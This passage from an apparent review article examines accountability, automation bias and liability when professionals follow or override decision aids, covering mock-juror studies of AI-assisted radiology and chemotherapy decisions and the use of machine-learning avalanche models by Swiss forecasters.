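The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that one would expect to see. This is a problem for holding overseers to account by asking how they reached a decision. An honest pilot may describe checks that never happened, so an inquiry would also need a record of what the pilot looked at.

### Later experiments with automation

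Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. One was the student experiment by Skitka and colleagues. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

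In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people shared resources with a computer-controlled partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more resources. The players' scores and the partner's scores differed between the groups, but there was no significant difference in the combined score, in people's ratings of their workload, or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a later report on this line of work, adds that accountable participants took more time.

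A 2023 experiment on hiring tested a weaker form of accountability. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes how 93 participants saw a dashboard with a computer's suitability score for each applicant and could open more detailed screens to verify it. The researchers told some participants that the system could make errors and reminded others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led people to check more, but the reminder did not. Overseers can ignore a reminder without consequence, unlike an interview they have to face.

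### What people answer for, and to whom

These mixed results fit the wider research on accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on many kinds of judgment and concluded that only rather specialised forms of accountability make people think harder. Self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that:

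- has views they do not know;
- is interested in accuracy;
- cares about how they decide more than about a particular outcome;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

The timing of accountability matters because people who have already taken a position tend to put the extra effort it prompts into defending that position. An unexpected inquiry can therefore lead people to give better excuses for their decisions without having improved the decisions themselves.

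In most jobs, people know roughly what their audience wants. Wilkins makes this point about managers and voters, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters. The Swiss forecasters' afternoon meeting comes closer to the ideal, because forecasters know in advance that well-informed colleagues may question them but can't be sure what those colleagues will propose. However, only forecasters who disagree with the median have to explain themselves, which makes agreeing easier.

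The difference between outcome and process accountability matters most when luck strongly affects results, as it does with road closures. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which people who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to persist with a failing investment. One proposed reason is that outcome accountability causes more stress. It also requires people to be right without giving them guidance on how to do so.

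Outcome accountability did better in some experiments. It improved performance on tasks that required judging a pattern as a whole, but worsened it on simple analytical tasks. In another experiment, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a decision rule the researchers had given them, because they looked for something better. Patil and colleagues suggest that this search could produce new ideas. It could also lead to algorithm aversion when people have a good decision aid.

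Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantages of process accountability in the laboratory carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures the evaluator would consider good, so they had to prepare a defence that would satisfy anyone. Organisations usually have written procedures and established habits, so process accountability there may simply encourage people to conform, even to poor practices.

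The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways unrelated to process or outcome. People under process accountability were often interviewed about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while those under outcome accountability sometimes just received a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues say that even small changes in wording can matter, such as asking people to explain a conclusion rather than requiring them to.

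*Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise the same concern about managers who receive advice from an algorithm. A manager who expects to report a decision to someone else may consider which adviser that person would trust, as well as which adviser is right.

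### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Which decision is easiest to defend depends on how other people assign blame. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

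| What jurors learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI had flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Compared with having no AI, overlooking something the AI had found added 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the small reductions in the middle row could be due to chance.

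Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist's defense. In the brain-bleed case, when the AI had flagged a bleed, telling jurors how often its flags were false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient from 73% to 49%. When the AI had found nothing, telling them how rarely it missed a bleed reduced the share from 50% to 34%. In the cancer case, the reductions were smaller and not statistically significant.

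These figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess had to assume in their model of blame. If a radiologist's personal loss from a miss is proportional to the share of jurors who side with the patient, an AI flag increases that loss by about 30% and lowers an action threshold of 2% to about 1.5%. This shift is smaller than in the earlier road example, where the penalty halved the threshold, but it could be larger in practice if an AI flag also makes patients more likely to sue.

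A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, examined whether the way a radiologist works affects blame. The 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a patient's brain bleed. Nearly 75% held that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore the reasons. The jurors may have seen the second review as a sign of care, and so judged the process as well as the outcome.

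### How people judge treatment decisions

Missing a finding is an omission, and jurors might think differently about a doctor who considers the AI's advice and then chooses a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a physician who treated a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

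In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. American juries decide malpractice cases after hearing experts from each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts. The researchers therefore also recruited 248 German physicians. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

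| Treatment and AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

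In the 2020 sample, participants rated a physician 1.22 points higher for giving the dose the AI had recommended, whether that dose was standard or non-standard. They rated a physician only 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose rather than the non-standard one, so following the AI mattered more to them than following normal practice.

By 2023 the advantage of having the AI's support had shrunk to 0.42 points among American adults. The pattern was the same, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was only about a third as large. The second experiment used a different survey company and excluded a larger share of participants, so the drop does not necessarily mean Americans have changed their minds about AI.

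A physician who receives standard advice from an AI can reduce blame by accepting it. When the advice is unusual, accepting it goes against normal practice and rejecting it goes against the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between these two choices in any of their groups, but their test could rule out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. For German physicians, the results are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the unusual advice.

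### Blame outside medicine

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could punish real people who had made selfish or generous decisions. They punished selfish behaviour more harshly if the person had ignored advice to be generous, and more leniently if the person had followed advice to be selfish. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

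When someone followed selfish advice, participants assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser (35.7 on average) than to a human one (37.8). This gap is tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual answers, which was about 26. Following advice therefore gives people some protection from blame, and the amount is about the same whether the adviser is an AI or a human.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied academic advising in which an AI corrected a human adviser's mistakes. The corrections did not measurably change participants' trust in the AI, and the researchers concluded that participants still held the human adviser responsible. They inferred this from trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility directly. The AI was also always right when it intervened.

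### Does blame make following the aid the safe choice?

These findings support a common argument that liability will push professionals to defer to AI. It needs five premises:

1. After harm, people blame an overseer more for overriding the aid than for following it.
2. Other people can find out about the override.
3. Overseers know this and worry about it.
4. The worry makes them follow advice that they would otherwise reject.
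5. Following the aid carries no comparable risk.

The experiments on jurors support the claim about blame fairly well for standard treatments and for abnormalities that an AI has flagged, but less well for unusual advice. All the medical experiments use short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear experts argue over whether the physician should have trusted the AI and would then discuss the case together.

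An override often leaves evidence. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. Radiologists who missed an abnormality were hard to defend even before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that jurors can see the abnormality once someone points it out, and then find it difficult to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. This hindsight bias could be stronger if an AI had drawn a box around the abnormality before the patient came to harm.

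Only some professionals seem to worry about overriding an AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for brain bleeds. Of these, 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. One wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me". The researchers did not ask whether the radiologists knew how jurors had responded in experiments. Some of the worry was about AI results that arrived after the radiologist had signed the report.

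The weakest premise is that such worries change decisions. Only two of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, which is little evidence that radiologists defer to it. However, people can follow advice they don't trust, as the nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did. Twenty of the radiologists (31%) said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and a few mentioned extra consultations. Asking a colleague to look at every disputed scan protects the radiologist but may not change the diagnosis.

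None of the juror experiments measured what doctors do when they expect blame, and the accountability experiments in simulators involved no lawsuits. A direct test would give doctors wrong AI advice and tell some of them that a mock jury would later review their decisions. Until someone runs this test, the closest evidence comes from records of real decisions, such as bail decisions by Kentucky judges who received recommendations.

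Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice law may also influence doctors through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers, even if doctors do not think about juries. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the follow-up juror study, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings could help hospitals choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case. In response, a hospital might require two reviews of each scan, which could improve checking but takes time, or a written reason for each override, which could discourage justified overrides.

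People who follow the aid can also be blamed. At least half of Bernstein's jurors sided with the patient even when the AI had made the same mistake as the doctor, unless they learned the AI's error rate. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article, argues that following an automated cue without consulting readily available evidence against it is plausibly a form of negligence. Prosecutions of people who relied on automation also show that the computer's agreement is not always a sufficient defence.

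Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of liability depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of being held liable if harm occurs. Suppose that, as in the brain-bleed experiment, the chance of liability after harm is 50% if a doctor follows the AI's advice and 73% if the doctor overrides it. If the doctor expects the advice to cause harm in 10% of cases, following it carries a 5% risk of liability. If overriding it would reduce the chance of harm to 6%, the risk of liability would be 4.4%, making the override safer for both the doctor and the patient.

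If the override would reduce the chance of harm only to 8%, the doctor's risk rises to 5.8%, although the patient would still be better off. On these figures, a doctor who cares only about liability will override the AI only when doing so prevents about a third or more of the expected harm.

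## Avalanche forecasts by people and by models, compared in service

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, researchers decided when the aid would fail. The avalanche forecasters in Davos work every winter day with models whose errors come from real weather and snow. Their records show how often the forecasters' assessments differ from the models' predictions, and how well each separates dangerous conditions from safe ones. It is much harder to tell from these records whether the forecasters were right when they disagreed with a model.

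### From weather stations to a danger level

The Swiss chain starts with automatic stations that measure temperature, humidity, wind, radiation and snow depth every half hour or hour. Most stand at the altitude where avalanches typically start. SNOWPACK, the physical simulation, uses the measurements to calculate the snow layers at each station on flat ground and on four imaginary 38-degree slopes facing north, east, south and west. It then uses a weather forecast to extend the simulation up to 27 hours ahead.

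SNOWPACK produces about 700 simulated snow covers every three hours for 142 stations in the Alps, far more than anyone could read before an afternoon briefing. Techel told Hartl that Swiss forecasters rarely used SNOWPACK until about 2020. They use it much more now because three machine-learning models extract the most relevant information from the simulations.

| Model | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
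| Danger-level model | Weather and simulated snow layers | The probability of each danger level from 1 to 4 |
| Instability model | Six properties of a weak layer and the slab of snow above it | The probability that the layer is weak enough for a person to trigger an avalanche |
| Natural-avalanche model | New snow over one and three days, and the instability model's output | The probability that at least one dry-snow avalanche of medium size or larger releases on its own near the station |

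The danger-level model averages the results of 1,000 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions. SLF also calculates an average of the danger levels, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives level 3 a probability of 40% and level 4 a probability of 60%, the most likely level is 4 and the average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6, which is closest to sub-level 4-.

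The instability model checks every layer in a simulated snow cover and keeps the highest probability, since one weak layer is enough for an avalanche. The natural-avalanche model takes a weighted average of three estimates, with half the weight on the one based on instability and a quarter each on those based on one day's and three days' new snow.

A computer then fills in the areas between the stations, using altitude and slope direction but not local terrain. Techel called the result "a kind of smearing of point information". None of the models can forecast a single slope.

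For the danger-level model, another program, which Winkler and colleagues call the "virtual forecaster", converts this map into the format of a forecaster's proposal. In each of 149 small regions, it finds the highest sub-level on any slope, the altitude above which the danger level applies and the slopes it affects.

### What the models leave out

The danger-level model lacks reports of avalanches and observers' tests of the snow. It covers only dry snow, so the forecasters assess wet-snow avalanches separately. Level 5 is so rare that the researchers merged it with level 4 when they trained the model.

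Errors in the weather forecast can also affect a model's danger rating. Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model*, describe a storm in March 2021 at Weissfluhjoch, a station above Davos. The weather model predicted too little snow. Its daily forecasts for 14 to 16 March added up to 40 cm, while a three-day total based partly on measurements was 59 cm. As a result, the danger-level model gave too low a probability of level 4, the level forecasters had published. When it ran on measured weather, its output came close to level 4.

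Models can also pick up people's weaknesses from their training data. When SLF compared the natural-avalanche model with radar that detects avalanches as they release, the model reacted slightly late. Techel thinks this is because the researchers trained it on human observations. Observers often notice an avalanche some time after it comes down, especially if falling snow blocks their view.

Forecasters need to know about these gaps to judge when to override the models. Techel considers it extremely important to train forecasters in what the models can and, above all, cannot do.

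### How the model joins the discussion

SLF introduced the danger-level model in stages. In winter 2020/21, one forecaster looked at its output solely to monitor how well it worked. From the next winter, the forecasters consulted it after they had agreed among themselves. Techel told Ottmer that it was especially useful for drawing exact boundaries between regions with different danger levels.

According to a press release on the news service idw, winter 2023/24 was the first in which the model was "sitting at the table" when forecasters decided on danger levels. The virtual forecaster was still a test version outside the forecasting software that winter, but SLF had built it in by early 2025.

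Three of SLF's nine forecasters are on duty at a time, according to SLF's *How is the avalanche bulletin produced?* They rotate through the roles of newcomer, principal and substitute, so that knowledge of the recent snow passes from one group to the next. The substitute mainly helps at busy times. In the procedure Techel described in 2025, two forecasters and the model each produce a proposal, and the discussion starts from the median, or middle value.

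The model can affect the median only when the two forecasters disagree. If both propose 3=, for example, the median is 3= whether the model gives 2+ or level 1.

If one forecaster proposes 2+, the other proposes 3= and the model gives 3-, the median is the model's 3-. If the model gave 3+ instead, the median would be 3=, the higher of the forecasters' two proposals. The model's output can affect where the starting point falls between the forecasters' proposals, but can't move it outside that range.

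Winkler and colleagues describe a slightly different rule that uses the average instead of the median. They count 2+ as 2.33 and 3= as 3. When both forecasters propose 3= and the model gives 2+, the average is (3 + 3 + 2.33)/3 = 2.78, which is closest to 3-. If the model gave level 1, the average would be 2.33, or 2+.

A median protects the forecast from a model that is badly wrong. An average lets a good model correct a mistake that both forecasters made, but it also lets a bad model pull the forecast away from the right answer.

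Winkler and colleagues give a day when it rained all the way up to the weather stations as an example of when forecasters might leave the model out. Forecasters can leave out a trainee's proposal in the same way. Under the median rule, leaving out the model changes the starting point only when the two forecasters disagree, which is also when another opinion could be most useful.

Techel told Hartl that the procedure works only if each participant is right more often than wrong. As with any majority vote, it also works better if the proposals are independent.

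### The first live test

Winter 2020/21 gives the cleanest comparison between the danger-level model and the forecasters, because the model was running live but did not yet influence the published forecast. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues compared the two on 138 days, at the altitudes and on the slopes each forecast covered. The model's danger level matched the published one 70.4% of the time, and when they differed, it was nearly always by one level.

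A model that always gave level 3 would have matched the published forecast only about 39% of the time. The actual model matched it 70% of the time, so it must have used information about changing conditions. It still disagreed with the forecasters often enough for the choice between them to matter.

The model's danger level was lower than the published one in 17% to 30% of cases, depending on the direction of the slope, and higher in only 4% to 11%. When the two disagreed, the published level was usually the model's second most likely level, with an average probability of about 30% to 45%. A forecaster who saw only the most likely level would not know that these disagreements were often close.

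Agreement was poor when the danger was high. The model's weighted average matched the published sub-level in 38% of cases at 3- but in fewer than 1% at 4=. This is partly because the average, as SLF calculates it, can reach 4 only if the model gives level 4 a probability of 100%. Levels 4 and 5 made up 5.5% of the published forecasts, so the overall figure of 70% mostly reflects ordinary winter conditions and gives a road official little reason to rely on the model in a major storm.

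A model can agree with the published forecast and still be wrong, because that forecast is itself a judgment. A model trained on past forecasts can repeat the forecasters' habitual mistakes, and those mistakes will count as successes in the comparison.

Pérez-Guillén and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one on published danger levels and the other on levels that people had checked afterwards. The first version reproduced what they describe as the forecasters' tendency to over-forecast, or give a higher danger level than conditions justified. The forecasters chose the second version for the live test, evidently because they did not want an aid that would repeat their caution. This choice also made the model more likely to disagree with them.

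### Testing forecasts against avalanches

A better test compares both the forecasters and the models with the avalanches that occurred. Techel and colleagues (2025) did this for the three winters from 2022/23 to 2024/25. Their records contained 2,977 dry-snow slab avalanches that released naturally and 1,223 that people triggered. About a third of the human-triggered avalanches caught at least one person. The researchers tested the models using the same predictions the forecasters had seen, which were available at three in the afternoon for noon the next day.

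Many avalanches happen at danger level 2 simply because level 2 is common, so counting avalanches at each level is not enough. The researchers also had no reliable record of slopes where no avalanche happened. To find out how common each kind of condition was, they therefore worked out what the published forecast and the models gave each day for 709 reference points across the Swiss mountains.

They then calculated an event ratio for each forecast value:

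event ratio = number of avalanches with that forecast value / number of reference cases with that forecast value

Suppose 2= applied to 10,000 reference cases and 20 avalanches, and 3= to 5,000 reference cases and 80 avalanches. The event ratios are 0.002 and 0.016, so avalanches were eight times as frequent at 3= as at 2=, relative to how often the conditions occurred. If the forecast is good, the ratio should rise steeply with the forecast danger, although it is not the probability that a slope will slide.

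The models give probabilities and the forecasters give sub-levels, so the researchers divided the models' predictions into groups the same size as the forecasters'. For example, in the comparison with the instability model, the published forecast put 36% of the reference cases at level 1, so the lowest 36% of the model's probabilities formed its lowest group.

The table shows how much the event ratio typically increased from one group to the next. A larger number means the forecast separated safe from dangerous conditions more sharply.

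| Forecast | Natural avalanches | Human-triggered avalanches |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the forecasters | 2.20 to 2.26 times | 1.53 to 1.67 times |
| Danger-level model | 2.00 times | About 1.5 times |
| Instability model | 1.63 times | About 1.5 times |
| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 times | Not compared |

The published forecasts have ranges because the researchers compared them with each model on a slightly different set of days. The event ratio for natural avalanches rose from the lowest group to the highest by a factor of more than 1,200 for the published forecasts, 1,163 for the danger-level model and 286 for the instability model.

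The forecasters' advantage was small but statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the natural-avalanche model (p = 0.08). The size of the advantage is more informative than the p-values because the researchers tested for a difference between sets of 100 random resamples of their data. With enough resamples, even a trivial difference can be significant in such a test.

Techel and colleagues compared the models working alone with forecasters who had access to the models' output while they prepared the forecast. The forecasters also had reports of recent avalanches and observations from the field, which the models did not have.

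On average, the forecasters' changes probably made the forecast slightly better at telling dangerous conditions from safe ones, and did not make it worse. This is more encouraging than the results of some of the medical experiments, where people with a very good aid performed worse than the aid alone. But the study can't show how much the models helped the forecasters, or whether the forecasters would have done just as well without them. Winter 2020/21 could offer a fairer comparison, because the forecasters' judgments were still separate from the danger-level model's predictions.

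An average over three winters could also hide a large advantage for human forecasters on a few important days, such as those at the start of a major avalanche period. If forecasters help most when they hear about avalanches missing from the models' inputs, their advantage should be concentrated on days with such reports. Researchers could test this by comparing those days with the rest.

For human-triggered avalanches, the comparison may understate the forecasters' skill, because skiers see the published forecast but not the models' predictions. Many skiers stay away from dangerous slopes when the forecast reaches level 4, so few trigger avalanches there. This is probably why the event ratio for the published forecasts fell in the highest group.

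An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* by Techel, Helfenstein and colleagues, partly addressed this problem by including places where people had skied without an accident. It compared 244 human-triggered avalanches from winter 2023/24 with 3,173 points on ski tours that people had uploaded to a route-planning website. It found no significant difference between the published forecast and either the danger-level model or the instability model. The sample was much smaller than in the later study, and the danger-level model's forecasts were available only from February, so the study could easily have missed a small advantage.

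Techel and colleagues conclude from the 2025 study that Swiss avalanche forecasting may be ready to move from forecasts made mainly by people to ones made by machines, but they say the models need to become more reliable in rare conditions. Small average differences support using the models for routine forecasts but are much weaker evidence for relying on them at level 5, which the danger-level model cannot predict.

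### Who is right when the danger eases

The event ratio measures how well a forecast ranks conditions from safe to dangerous, but not whether the forecast is too high overall. If the forecasters had raised every rating by one sub-level, the ranking and the event ratios would have been the same. In signal detection terms, the study measures something like d′ but not the criterion.

A clear case for comparison involves a persistent weak layer, which is old snow that can remain weak long after new snow buries it. At Weissfluhjoch in February 2021, the danger-level model's weighted average fell from 3 to 1.5, while the published forecast came down gradually from 3+ at the start of the month to 1 by the end.

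Pérez-Guillén and colleagues found that the model agreed with the forecasters less often in regions where persistent weak layers were a frequent problem (correlation of -0.52), and more often in regions where new snow was the frequent problem (0.42).

There is good reason to suspect that the model's danger level falls too soon after snowfall. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raises or lowers a prediction. They found that the three-day and seven-day totals of new snow were among the five most influential inputs at every danger level. Inputs describing the snow's stability mattered much less. After a week without snowfall, the strongest signs of danger are gone from the model's inputs, even if the weak layer remains.

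But the forecasters may also be too slow to lower the danger level. Their earlier forecasts tended to be too high when checked afterwards. One-sided feedback may encourage caution, since forecasters may learn from an accident that they lowered the level too early, but may see only quiet days if they lower it too late.

Both explanations could be true, with the right level somewhere between the model's and the forecasters'. Techel told Hartl that SLF had not yet decided whether or how to take the model into account in this situation. In practice, the median rule favours the forecasters, because if both of them think the danger is still at level 3, the model's lower proposal does not change the starting point.

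Researchers could investigate the question by calculating the event ratio for cases in which forecasters gave level 3 because of an old weak layer and the model gave level 2. If avalanches were about as frequent in these cases as in other level 3 conditions, that would support the forecasters, whereas a frequency typical of level 2 would support the model. The researchers would have to allow for skiers who stayed away because of the published forecast, and might need several winters to collect enough cases.

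Even clear evidence of over-forecasting would not show that road officials were over-cautious, because an official who knows the forecast tends to be high in these conditions could adjust for that.

### Reviewing forecasts in hindsight

Another way to look for over-forecasting is to ask people to rate the danger again once they know what happened. Logan and Greene, in *Assessing the Colorado Avalanche Information Center's Backcountry Avalanche Forecasts*, report 1,170 such assessments from three winters between 2017 and 2022. The assessors used records of weather, snow and avalanches from before and after each day. Teams of at least three people made the original forecasts and had to agree on them.

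The assessors gave the same overall danger level as the forecast in 84% of cases. They judged the forecast too high in 97 cases and too low in 90. Logan and Greene conclude that the forecasts had little systematic bias.

Looking at one danger level at a time can give a different impression. When the forecast was level 3, the assessors gave a lower level 20% of the time and a higher one 2% of the time, which looks like over-forecasting. But when the assessors chose level 3, the forecast had been lower 21% of the time and higher 3% of the time, which looks like under-forecasting.

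Both patterns come from the same table. Danger level 2 was much more common than level 4, so level 3 was most often confused with level 2. Someone who studied only the days with a high forecast could mistake this for caution.

The assessors most often disagreed with the forecasters at the end of a period of avalanches, when they thought the forecasters could have lowered the danger level sooner. They also often disagreed when avalanche activity jumped for a single day and the forecast had been too low.

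A forecast that is slow to change would give danger levels that are too low when conditions suddenly worsen and too high when they improve. Similarly, in the Swiss comparison, the model's danger level often rose several hours before the published forecast during snowstorms and fell sooner afterwards. Some of this delay comes from the publication schedule, because SLF issues its forecast only once or twice a day while the model produces new output every three hours.

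Slow adjustment is only part of the explanation. On days when the Colorado forecast was too high, the forecasters had tended to allow for the upper end of the predicted snowfall, which builds a safety margin into the danger level itself. Logan and Greene consider this margin acceptable for public safety, although they do not want to be "crying wolf".

The Colorado assessments, which did not compare forecasters with a model, give some support to the view that forecasters lower the danger level too slowly. But the assessors relied heavily on the number of reported avalanches, which can fall because the snow has become stronger or because fewer people are out on the slopes. They also knew in hindsight that a period of avalanches was ending, which made it easier to see when forecasters could have lowered the danger level.

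### A shared aid in 26 warning services

The EAWS matrix, a lookup table shared by European forecasters, is a much simpler aid. Forecasters choose a class for each of three factors (stability, frequency of unstable spots and avalanche size), and the matrix suggests a danger level. In some cases it shows a second level in brackets, because at least 30% of the experts who helped develop it chose a different level.

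*The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Techel, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examined how 26 warning services used the current version of the matrix in its first three winters. For dry-snow avalanches, the median service departed from the matrix's suggested danger level in only 4% of cases. In Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland, the figure was between 36% and 39%.

The Swiss forecasters assessed the three factors for internal purposes and agreed on the danger level separately in their discussion, without using the matrix. The researchers then entered the median of the forecasters' assessments into the matrix and compared its output with the published forecast. The Swiss figure therefore does not mean that the forecasters rejected the matrix more than a third of the time.

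The method may also have added some disagreement. Swiss forecasters can place a factor between two classes, and the researchers randomly assigned such cases to one of the two. They also counted a forecast as a departure when it used the level in brackets.

The services most often used the combination of poor stability in some places and medium-sized avalanches. For this combination, the matrix suggests danger level 2 and shows level 3 in brackets. Swiss forecasters gave level 3 in 57% of 964 such cases. Services in Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino, which did use the matrix, gave level 3 in 25% of 282 cases.

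Swiss forecasters may be more cautious than their neighbours, or they may mean something slightly different by "poor" or "some". The records can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can measure the danger level or the frequency of unstable spots independently.

The 4% figure is just as hard to interpret. Techel and colleagues distinguish compliance (giving the level the matrix suggests) from accuracy (giving the level that fits the real conditions). Forecasters could comply almost every time because the matrix is good, because they trust it too much, or because they adjust their inputs until the matrix gives the level they already had in mind.

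In the last case, forecasters in effect override the aid, but the records don't show it. A forecaster who wants level 3 can change "some" unstable spots to "many" so that the matrix suggests level 3. The final forecast then agrees with the matrix's suggestion, although the forecaster's judgment determined both. Techel and colleagues consider this possible but have no direct evidence of it.

If two forecasters differ by one class on one factor half of the time, and agree on everything else, the matrix will give them different danger levels in about 21% of cases. A service could therefore follow the matrix perfectly and still issue inconsistent forecasts.

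Agreement can hide different judgments, as forecasts of wet-snow and gliding-snow avalanches show. Forecasters in Bavaria described stability as "very poor" in 92% of cases and still agreed with the matrix 99% of the time. Those in Switzerland and Tyrol also often used "very poor" but agreed with the matrix much less.

The regions differed most in the avalanche size their forecasters chose. At danger level 1, Bavarian forecasters chose the smallest size in 93% of cases, compared with 37% in Switzerland and 13% in Tyrol. Bavaria's avalanches may really have been smaller, or its forecasters may have learned which combination of inputs gives level 1.

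There is better evidence that the matrix reflects a shared understanding of danger. When forecasters chose poor stability, some unstable spots and medium-sized avalanches, those who leaned towards "very poor" stability or "many" unstable spots were more likely to give level 3. This was true in the three services that used the matrix and also in Switzerland, where forecasters set the danger level without the matrix and so could not have been complying with it.

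To find out whether the matrix improves judgment, researchers would need to record the danger level each forecaster chooses before seeing the matrix's suggestion, and any changes the forecaster makes to the inputs afterwards. Even in a service with few recorded overrides, forecasters might often be overriding the matrix by changing its inputs.

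## Exercises and interviews with practitioners

Published forecasts leave out most of the reasoning behind them. To study that reasoning, researchers give many professionals the same case or interview them about their work. Exercises can measure how much people disagree, and interviews can reveal reasons and workarounds that never reach official records. Neither method shows how often forecasters are wrong on the job. Interviews are also poor evidence of what caused an error, because people don't always know why they decided as they did, as with the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

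### Ten scenarios, 68 forecasters

Lazar, Trautman and colleagues (2016), in *North American Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 68 public forecasters to rate the same ten scenarios. Forty-three worked in the United States, 14 in Canada and 11 in New Zealand, and together they made up about two-thirds of the public forecasters in those countries. The researchers based each scenario on a real forecast and changed the place names. Participants read about the weather, the snowpack and recent avalanches, then chose one danger level for the next 24 hours. The North American scale has five levels, like the European one.

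No scenario received the same rating from every forecaster. The closest was a quiet spell with little new snow, which 88% rated level 1 and the rest level 2. In each of the other nine scenarios, only 40% to 63% of forecasters chose the most common rating, and at least three levels were chosen. Forecasters chose four different levels in two scenarios, one with rain on new snow and the other with a gradual build-up of snow on a deep weak layer.

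Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring levels, but some was wider, even among colleagues. In ten of the thirteen services with at least three forecasters in the exercise, colleagues' ratings of at least one scenario spanned three levels. For example, one forecaster might have chosen level 2 and another level 4 from the same information.

American forecasters tended to give lower ratings than the others and seldom used level 5. Their ratings differed significantly from the Canadians' in five scenarios and from the New Zealanders' in three. They may have been more willing to accept risk, or they may have understood the levels differently. Clark (2019) points out in *Exploring the link between the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard* that the framework North American forecasters share for describing avalanche hazard has no explicit link to the danger scale. They must therefore rely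 on their own judgment to choose a level, so either explanation is possible.

The exercise probably overstates how much published forecasts would differ. Participants worked alone and hadn't followed the snowpack through the winter, whereas forecasters on duty know the season's history and can discuss a difficult day with colleagues.

### Using expert judgment to check a model

These results limit what a comparison with one expert can reveal about a model. In nine of the ten scenarios, a model that always gave the forecasters' most common rating would still have disagreed with a randomly chosen forecaster 37% to 60% of the time. A researcher therefore needs to know how often forecasters agree with each other before deciding that a model agrees with them too rarely.

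The median rating of a panel is a steadier reference than one forecaster's rating. Suppose half of all forecasters would rate a certain day at level 3, a quarter at level 2 and a quarter at level 4. A forecaster chosen at random would give level 3 50% of the time. The median of three independent forecasters would be level 3 about 69% of the time, and the median of five about 79%.

In nine of the ten scenarios, the most common rating matched the one in the original forecast. This agreement is encouraging, but the original rating was also a judgment, and a larger panel can't remove an error that its members share. Given the national differences, an American panel might find a model too cautious when a Canadian panel would find it about right.

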